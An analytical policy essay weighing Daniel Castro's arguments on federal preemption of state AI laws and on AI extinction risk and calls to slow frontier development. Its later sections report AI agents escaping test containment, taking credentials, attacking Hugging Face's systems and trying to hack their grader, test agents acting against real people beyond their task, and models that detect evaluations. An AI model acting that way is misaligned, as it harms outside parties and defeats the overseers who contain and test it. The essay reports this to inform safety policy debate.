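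Wiener called the claim that the bill had no empirical basis "patently absurd." His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, cites the support of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a survey in which 73 percent of AI researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups obtaining AI. These show that many experts were worried, which is weaker evidence than an observed harm or a test showing that a model can help build a weapon. But SB 1047 would have required developers to run such tests, so if the evidence was thin in 2024, that was a reason to want the testing provisions, whatever one thought of the rest. The deepfake laws were not an alternative, since they do nothing about cyberattacks or weapons.

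Supporters also had a good answer to the warning that developers would leave California. Wiener pointed out in August 2024 that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters, so a company could avoid the bill only by giving up its Californian customers. But this reply supports Castro's case for federal law. If a company that moves to Texas must still follow California's rules, then California's legislature is setting terms for companies and customers in states that did not elect it.

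### Preemption before a federal law

In his statement on the veto, Castro asked Congress to preempt state AI laws by replacing them with federal law. Republicans in Congress tried something similar in 2025 by adding a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opposition to preemption was weaker than that vote suggests. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, the Center for American Progress opposed the ban but attributed its defeat to poor drafting and the constraints of the budget process.

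Castro called the vote "a major setback for U.S. leadership in AI." In ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025), he argued that a moratorium would give Congress time to write one consistent framework without ending oversight. He urged Congress to bring the moratorium back as a separate bill.

The moratorium was very broad and would have given the public no new federal protection while it lasted. The Center for American Progress warned that the Senate version, which had no exception for criminal laws, could have blocked a Utah statute on AI-generated images of child abuse. It also warned that the moratorium would arguably have displaced Minnesota's and Texas's laws on election deepfakes. Castro had praised targeted laws of this kind in California ten months earlier.

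In November 2025, Castro answered 15 common objections in *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong*. One objection was that preemption would leave a gap in regulation. He replied that laws on fraud, discrimination and product liability would still apply, and that Congress had already passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent. He would let states regulate how schools or police use AI, but not how companies develop it. He compared this to states requiring cyclists to wear helmets without regulating the design of bicycles.

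States leave most rules on bicycle design to the federal government, which has had safety standards for bicycles since the 1970s. Castro's other comparisons, airline safety and food labels, also involve federal rules. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (2025), Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed a century of preemption decisions for the Carnegie Endowment and found that Congress usually displaces state law only when it puts a federal rule in its place. They add that the Supreme Court has held that Congress can forbid states to legislate in a field only if it also regulates the private parties involved.

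Castro had a political reason for wanting preemption to come first. He accused advocates of shopping for the friendliest legislature and argued that they would compromise in Congress only if they could no longer do so. He may be right about the advocates, but a moratorium would also remove the industry's incentive to compromise, because a company facing no state rules on model development has little reason to accept federal ones.

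Fu and Phillips-Robins give an example from car emissions that suggests state laws can get both sides to negotiate. When California issued the first limits in the early 1960s, carmakers argued that the state was a special case and other states didn't need to follow. They began asking for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and others considered their own limits. Congress authorized federal standards in 1965 and overrode state standards in 1967, except California's.

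### SB 53 and the states as testing grounds

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047. According to Omaar in *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations must notify the state of new releases. They have 15 days to report a catastrophic safety incident, but only one day if it puts anyone's life in danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, send summaries of their risk assessments to the state, secure unreleased models and maintain a channel for whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

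Omaar liked much of SB 53. She called incident reporting vital, commended the whistleblower protections, and preferred letting firms publish their own frameworks to the audits in SB 1047. She thought the revenue and computing thresholds were crude, but wrote that a federal law with these elements could still have been a net improvement. She objected to SB 53 because a state had passed it. She argued that state laws on frontier AI fragment the market "by definition," so no version of the bill could help innovation nationally.

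One of her two predictions was that other states would copy the idea but change the details, and they did. New York passed its RAISE Act, and the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which added independent audits.

She also expected Republicans to treat California's law as the Democrats' opening position, which would make a federal compromise harder. The evidence so far suggests otherwise. In July 2026 three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that also requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, almost exactly the same as in SB 53 (text reproduced by Counsel Stack). An earlier House draft had expanded on Illinois's audit provisions, and IAPP's *A view from DC* described its timing, so soon after the Illinois vote, as probably no coincidence.

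CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* applied the phrase "laboratories of democracy" to states' frontier AI bills in 2026. Castro rejects that idea for AI because an experiment on a nationally distributed model affects people in every state. His best example is political speech, where one legislature might dictate how chatbots discuss abortion or race, and a company that kept a single version of its product would then apply that state's preference everywhere. The objection is much weaker against SB 53. If a developer publishes a safety framework because California requires it, residents of Ohio can read it too, and their chatbot is no worse.

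### What the patchwork costs

Castro warns of "50 conflicting" rulebooks but doesn't estimate what state AI laws cost in any of his 15 answers. In 2022, he and two ITIF colleagues estimated that state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years if all 50 states passed one.

Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024, but the content of these laws was less alarming than the total. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, 17 dealt with political advertising, and many of the remaining laws set up study groups or funded research. Only Colorado imposed broad duties on developers, for systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that the feared chaos had not happened, but they agreed with Castro that developing large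 models is a national business and the strongest candidate for federal rules.

Colorado's law did not survive in its original form either. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit against it, the state's attorney general paused enforcement, and a court then blocked the law, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). By June 2026, Colorado's legislators had advanced a narrower replacement. Still, 29 states had already enacted AI laws that year, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

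Castro argues that small companies suffer most from regulation because they cannot hire hundreds of lawyers, but that depends on the law. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, and SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with large revenues. California's AB 2013 supports his argument better because it makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data. In *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan gave the law's application to developers of any size as a reason to preempt it.

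His timing is also in tension with his case against precaution. In September 2024 he asked Congress to act against "the potential emergence of a patchwork of conflicting state laws." He wanted Congress to restrict the states before a predicted harm occurred, which is how advocates of precaution reason about AI. Waiting would have been fairly safe, since Congress can override a state law after it passes. When Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, federal legislation overrode the requirement less than a month after it took effect.

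### The White House framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a four-page National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to keep states from regulating AI development. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes the framework as a non-binding list of recommendations. In *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy*, Castro (2026) called it "exactly the kind of AI agenda Congress should have been pursuing all along."

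The framework offered only a little more than the moratorium had. According to Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, it would impose obligations on developers only in the area of child safety. It proposed no safety evaluation of frontier models before release, and it would stop states from penalizing developers when others use their models unlawfully.

Castro's case for preemption depends on general laws being able to deal with AI. Just Security points out that AI companies dispute this in court. When families sue over chatbots they link to suicides, developers argue that a chatbot is a service and so falls outside product liability law, and that they owe its users no duty of care. If courts accept those arguments, general laws will not cover some of the harms Castro says they cover, and federal preemption might stop states from closing the gap with AI-specific statutes.

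It can also be hard to tell development from use. A state might require companies to check training data for bias before they release a model to consumers. That rule governs how a company builds its model, but it is meant to protect people from how others use it.

### The federal alternative

In 2024, Omaar said California should leave the safety of frontier AI models to the federal government. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute under an executive order from President Biden, and its National Institute of Standards and Technology was consulting on safety standards. Omaar called this work commendable and said Wiener was wrong to think federal action was unlikely.

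By December 2024, Omaar and Castro were describing federal efforts as "disjointed" in *House AI Report Lays the Foundation for a Clear, Credible U.S. Vision* (2024). President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, according to Controlplane Labs' blog post *They Asked for Regulation*, narrowed its mission to cybersecurity, biosecurity and the evaluation of foreign systems. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reported that, as of June 2026, it still had no funding without congressional approval. Even at its start, the institute could not have made developers do what SB 1047 would have required, so it was never a full substitute for the bill.

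Congress did begin serious work in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating model development, but not the use of AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it proposed transparency rules and independent audits for the most powerful systems.

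Michelle Lopes Maldonado, the Center for Data Innovation's associate director of AI policy, wrote its response, *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance* (2026). She called transparency, licensed auditors and a single federal standard "the right building blocks," but asked for changes to the details. Her support was notable because the Center's analysts had criticized SB 1047's audits, and Omaar and Castro's 2024 paper had called compulsory audits of high-risk systems impractical for the time being. The auditing field may have matured since, but the Center has also consistently been more willing to accept federal duties than state ones.

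Critics wanted the same federal duties without the limit on states. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) published a letter that read, "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it." The legal research group LawAI considered the draft the best federal proposal yet but opposed passing it unless Congress narrowed the preemption and strengthened the government's powers somewhat.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, went some way toward this. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, in *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), sets out duties that grow with the developer:

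| Developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Main added duties |
|---|---|
| Any | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit |
| Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending | Retain a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

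The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model's development or release after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. Renewal would require a new finding, and the developer could challenge either order in court. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, but they could still regulate how people use AI. This preemption clause targets SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the preemption and the lack of a whistleblower channel. Omaar had specifically praised the whistleblower channel in SB 53.

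A single federal rulebook can therefore be stricter than the state laws it replaces. SB 53, for example, gives California no power to suspend a model. Castro wrote in his 15 answers that a federal standard might or might not be stronger, and that Congress was the right body to weigh safety against national security and competition with China. Accepting that argument for federal authority is no particular reason to share his view of how much Congress should regulate.

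LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on July 23 and lists no further action as of September. That month, Senate negotiators were discussing a separate bill that would make developers design their models to prevent catastrophes, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state laws. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks, that they had published no text, and that they still disagreed over who would test the models. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted neither proposal, and SB 53 remained in force.

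## Extinction risk and calls to slow frontier AI

In September 2026, some of the people asking for precaution were building frontier AI. Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on September 7, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that two current Anthropic employees backed parts of his account. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction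 warning* (2026). The Pentagon rejected the extinction warning.

Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked outside computer systems during a test. He wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would take time to make each model safe.

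Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already gone further, with a bill to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and temporarily pause advanced AI development. In a statement published by ITIF (2026), Castro called a ban "a profound mistake." He said that AI's benefits were already tangible while many of the most dire risks remained speculative, and that China would not stop just because the United States did.

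He gave his fuller answer on September 16, in an article for the Center for Data Innovation. He argued that nobody has the data to calculate a probability of extinction. Extinction would require a long chain of conditions, and researchers have seen only pieces of it. Earlier predictions of technological catastrophe did not come true, he wrote. More capable AI might also make AI safer, in which case slowing down would mean losing some safety as well as progress.

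### The 10 percent figure

Castro is right that nobody has measured this risk. No AI system has ever tried to exterminate humanity, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability, and no model calculates it from today's capabilities. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment. Other researchers' judgments range from 10 or 20 percent to far higher, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

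In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars, put it at 0.38 percent. Built In's *Could AI Achieve Superintelligence?* notes that the experts kept their view after learning of the superforecasters' answers. The eightfold gap between groups that studied the same question shows that their estimates don't come directly from data.

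But the 10 percent figure, which Castro calls the "new twist" in an old argument, isn't new. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, or at 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-related departure or mass statement from frontier labs since 2023. The warnings are old, as Castro says, but the case for acting on them can still change. In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. He thinks current models are capable enough for researchers to do so.

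In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice, arguing that the size of the extinction risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is a good reason to distrust any single estimate of it, but it does little to support Castro's case, because developers and governments can also choose the speed of development.

### Five links in a chain

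Castro lists what would have to happen for AI to cause extinction. A system would have to become vastly more capable, have objectives that conflict with human interests, and gain enough autonomy and resources to pursue them. People would have to fail to detect or contain it, and it would then have to overcome any remaining technical, institutional or physical obstacles.

A long chain sounds improbable because the probabilities of its links multiply. If each of the five links has a 50 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. For that combined chance to reach 10 percent, each link would need a chance of about 63 percent.

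However, the links may share a cause. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each link has a 90 percent chance of holding if it is hard and a 10 percent chance if it is easy. Each link still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is almost ten times as high as it would be if the links were independent.

| Chance of each link if AI is hard to control | If AI is easy to control | Overall chance of each link | Chance of all five |
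|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent | 3.1 percent |
| 70 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent | 8.5 percent |
| 90 percent | 10 percent | 50 percent | 29.5 percent |
| 100 percent | 0 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |

Nuclear engineers know that safety systems can fail together. In 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a cable fire that disabled several safety systems at once. Multiplying the systems' separate failure rates would have made this seem nearly impossible.

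The links in an AI extinction scenario plausibly share causes too. A system capable enough to acquire money and computing power would probably also be better at hiding what it was doing. But dependence between the links can also lower the risk, because people who notice an early failure may tighten control before the later links occur.

Castro leaves the reader with the impression that a long chain means a small risk, though he gives no numbers and never says that the links are independent. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of six steps in a similar chain, assuming that the earlier steps had happened, which accounts for the dependence between them. His estimates were 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, which give a combined risk of about 5 percent by 2070. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. These are also guesses, but Carlsmith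 took the chain seriously and still ended up near Hubinger's figure.

### What happened in the 2026 tests

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, compared the extinction argument with the record from 2023 to 2025. He found no sustained self-improvement by AI and no autonomous strategic awareness, both of which he considered necessary to the argument. That supported Castro's view at the time, but events in 2026 have made it less secure.

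In July, OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them during a test. They reached the internet, obtained credentials and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei writes that they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. The economic damage was minimal and nobody was hurt. Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents.

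Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. The institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring. By October it could resume most of its testing.

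Castro wrote in September that researchers had seen AI agents behave unexpectedly "in controlled environments," but the July agents had already left theirs. They did things their developer didn't want, gained access to outside resources and evaded containment for a time. That single event involved parts of three of Castro's links, which is a reason to doubt that the links are independent.

The incidents fall far short of the whole chain. Nothing suggests that the agents had a goal of harming people, and OpenAI contained them. The institute's response also fits the approach Castro favors, which is to find a fault, fix it and carry on. That approach works as long as the first serious failure is small enough to recover from.

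Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast, and he runs a company with a stake in the policy. But such an event would count as a catastrophe under any of the American frontier bills, even without human extinction. Castro aims most of his argument at extinction, the least certain of the harms that worry Amodei, so even a complete rebuttal of that risk would leave much of the case for pacing unanswered.

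### Grey goo and the Large Hadron Collider

Castro compares the warnings about AI to two earlier scares. Engineers imagined "grey goo," a mass of self-replicating nanomachines that consumes the world. Others feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the planet.

The collider is a poor comparison for AI because physicists could check its safety against nature. Cosmic rays, some with energies above the collider's, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. CERN, which runs the collider, published this argument before switching the machine on in 2008. Nobody has a comparable natural experiment for AI that is more capable than people. The collider's builders were also confident that it was safe, while some AI developers are not confident that AI is. The grey goo warning has not been tested,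 because nobody has built the machines.

Warnings that proved right are also easy to find. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Castro is right that describing a frightening scenario doesn't show that it is likely, but failed predictions about other technologies are weak evidence that it won't happen.

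### Does capability make AI harder to control?

Castro argues that a more capable AI might be better at recognizing dangerous actions and following constraints, and would give researchers better tools for finding security flaws and testing safeguards. He concludes that the evidence "does not establish that capability growth inevitably makes AI harder to control."

Some evidence supports Castro. The UK government reported in December 2025 that its testers took several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation of models. That was roughly a 40-fold improvement, though every system they tested remained vulnerable. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also say stronger models follow users' intentions better most of the time, but that the consequences can be more severe when the models don't.

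However, a model that better resists malicious users can still be harder to supervise. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) drew on the AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models and found that many of the properties that help overseers catch an agent doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They consider oversight increasingly critical because developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended.

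Better average behavior doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but people give it ten times as many tasks, the number of failures rises fivefold. If overseers also catch a smaller share of those failures, the risk can grow.

None of this makes loss of control inevitable, so Castro's sentence still holds. But the word "inevitably" makes it very easy to defend. A government deciding whether to require stronger safeguards needs to know whether control is getting harder now, and the institute's findings suggest that it is, in one important respect.

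Castro's point about better safety tools holds only if the tools arrive before the dangers they are meant to handle. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, agrees with Castro that building safer AI will take more powerful AI. Nolan reports that Pachocki still favors voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules that might hold every company to a more measured pace.

### Acting without a probability

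Castro argues that because no one has measured the probability of extinction, governments should fund research and leave development alone. This follows only if wrongly restricting AI would be worse than wrongly failing to restrict it.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma." Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report recommends no policy, but it notes that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often detect when they are being tested. This weakens the case for waiting for better evidence, since some of that evidence is getting harder to collect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that the risk of catastrophe might already be too high by the time researchers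 understand AI's risks rigorously, though it admitted that it was unclear how to solve this problem.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended precaution for such cases in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He took from John Rawls the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner thought the rule reasonable only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. He also required the feared outcome to be realistic.

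Castro insists that there are no reliable probabilities of extinction. Extinction would be unacceptable, but whether it is a realistic risk is part of the dispute. His case is stronger on the benefits, because he expects AI to speed up medical research, which matters a great deal to people who are seriously ill. It also matters to Amodei, whose father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. The prospect of faster cures is a strong argument against a permanent ban, but a weaker one against slowing down to gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

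Castro's argument about China also applies here. If the United States stopped while China continued, Americans would face the same danger from AI and a stronger rival as well, so a ban by one country might not be the cautious option. This is his best objection to the Sanders and Casar bill. It is weaker against Amodei's plan, which is meant to preserve the American lead and eventually bring in other governments, though Amodei concedes that some of the steps may be much harder than others.

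The trade-off remains even if one declines to name a probability. Suppose a one-year slowdown cut the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could prevent one death in ten, the same delay would lead to 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Slightly different assumptions would reverse which number is larger. The comparison depends almost entirely on how much a delay would reduce the risk. Amodei expects a large reduction but gives no figure, and Castro's case against slowing down includes no estimate either.

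A conditional rule would avoid some of this guesswork. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes identifying in advance which kinds of automated AI research could create severe risks and setting a threshold for each. Companies that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. IFP argues that innovation as a whole need not slow. This is closer to Castro's principles than a ban, because the rule would apply only after someone observed a particular activity, but he would still have to accept a limit that takes effect before anyone is harmed.

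### What Castro and his colleagues would do

Castro wants governments and companies to test models for dangerous capabilities, contain and monitor them better, and study alignment and interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model). He also considers a national program to use AI for cyber defense urgent, because frontier models can find and exploit flaws in existing software. Earlier, in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), he favored incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems.

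Most people who want a slowdown would welcome all of this, but they disagree with him about what should happen when a test goes badly. In his statement on the Sanders and Casar bill, Castro named no result that would justify holding a model back. If the decision stays with the developer, the company making it loses money by waiting. Karpf (2026) raised a similar doubt about Amodei's plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed rules for the industry.

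Castro's colleagues have been more specific about which rules they oppose. After the July incident, several politicians proposed kill switches. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the government order developers to shut down dangerous systems, and a similar one by Senator John Kennedy failed on the Senate floor in September. David Kertai argued in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem* that a remote shutdown mechanism would attract hackers and that someone might forge a shutdown order. Developers can already switch off their own services, and a narrower step, such as revoking an agent's credentials, is often better. Developers of open models may be unable to shut down copies on other people's computers, a problem that also arose in drafting SB 1047.

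Kertai's best evidence is the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI did not publicly connect the activity to its own systems until four days after the agents got in, and a government cannot order the shutdown of a system it hasn't identified. Even after a shutdown, OpenAI would have had to secure everything the agents had already reached.

These are good reasons not to rely on a kill switch, but they count less against having one. Kertai accepts that an emergency shutdown could be useful once officials have identified a dangerous system. He also worries that shutdown powers make foreign customers distrust American AI, citing the Commerce Department forcing Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models. But the department did that without a kill-switch law, and a statute specifying when the government may intervene could make such orders more predictable.

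Michelle Lopes Maldonado objects to how these laws define a frontier model. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, she points out that no model on the market had crossed the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations when the Biden administration first used it in 2023. The research group Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers can also stay below the threshold by deriving a smaller model from a powerful one. Newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, and a count of training operations doesn't include that. She wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

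Her criticism is fair, since a fixed threshold would burden harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. But her alternative has a drawback she doesn't mention. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but learns what the model can do only afterwards, as Omaar stressed when she criticized SB 1047. Tests of capability are also becoming less reliable. Regulators could still use a computing threshold as a quick first filter to choose which models to examine, then decide which of those face the heavier duties based on capability.

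### What changed after 2019

In 2019, Castro and McLaughlin called Elon Musk's warnings "nonsense," and ITIF (2019) promoted their report by complaining about "hypothetical worst-case scenarios." In December 2025, the Center was still summarizing Castro's view by saying that AI systems were "powerful tools, not autonomous threats." Nine months later, he wrote that the lab leaders' expertise was "worth considering." He allowed that superintelligence might be possible and not far off, and said that potentially catastrophic risks justify research "precisely because uncertainty remains."

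Castro's conclusion hardly changed. He still expects people who want to restrict AI to show that catastrophe is likely, and he wants development to continue in the meantime.

Castro's softer tone makes it harder to limit his 2019 exception to nuclear power, since he now describes some AI risks as potentially catastrophic too. He could reply that physicists understood radiation and chain reactions before anyone built a nuclear power station, while nobody can describe in comparable detail how AI would cause extinction. That difference is real, but Congress required licenses for private reactors in 1954, three years before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened, so it had no record of power-station accidents to go by.
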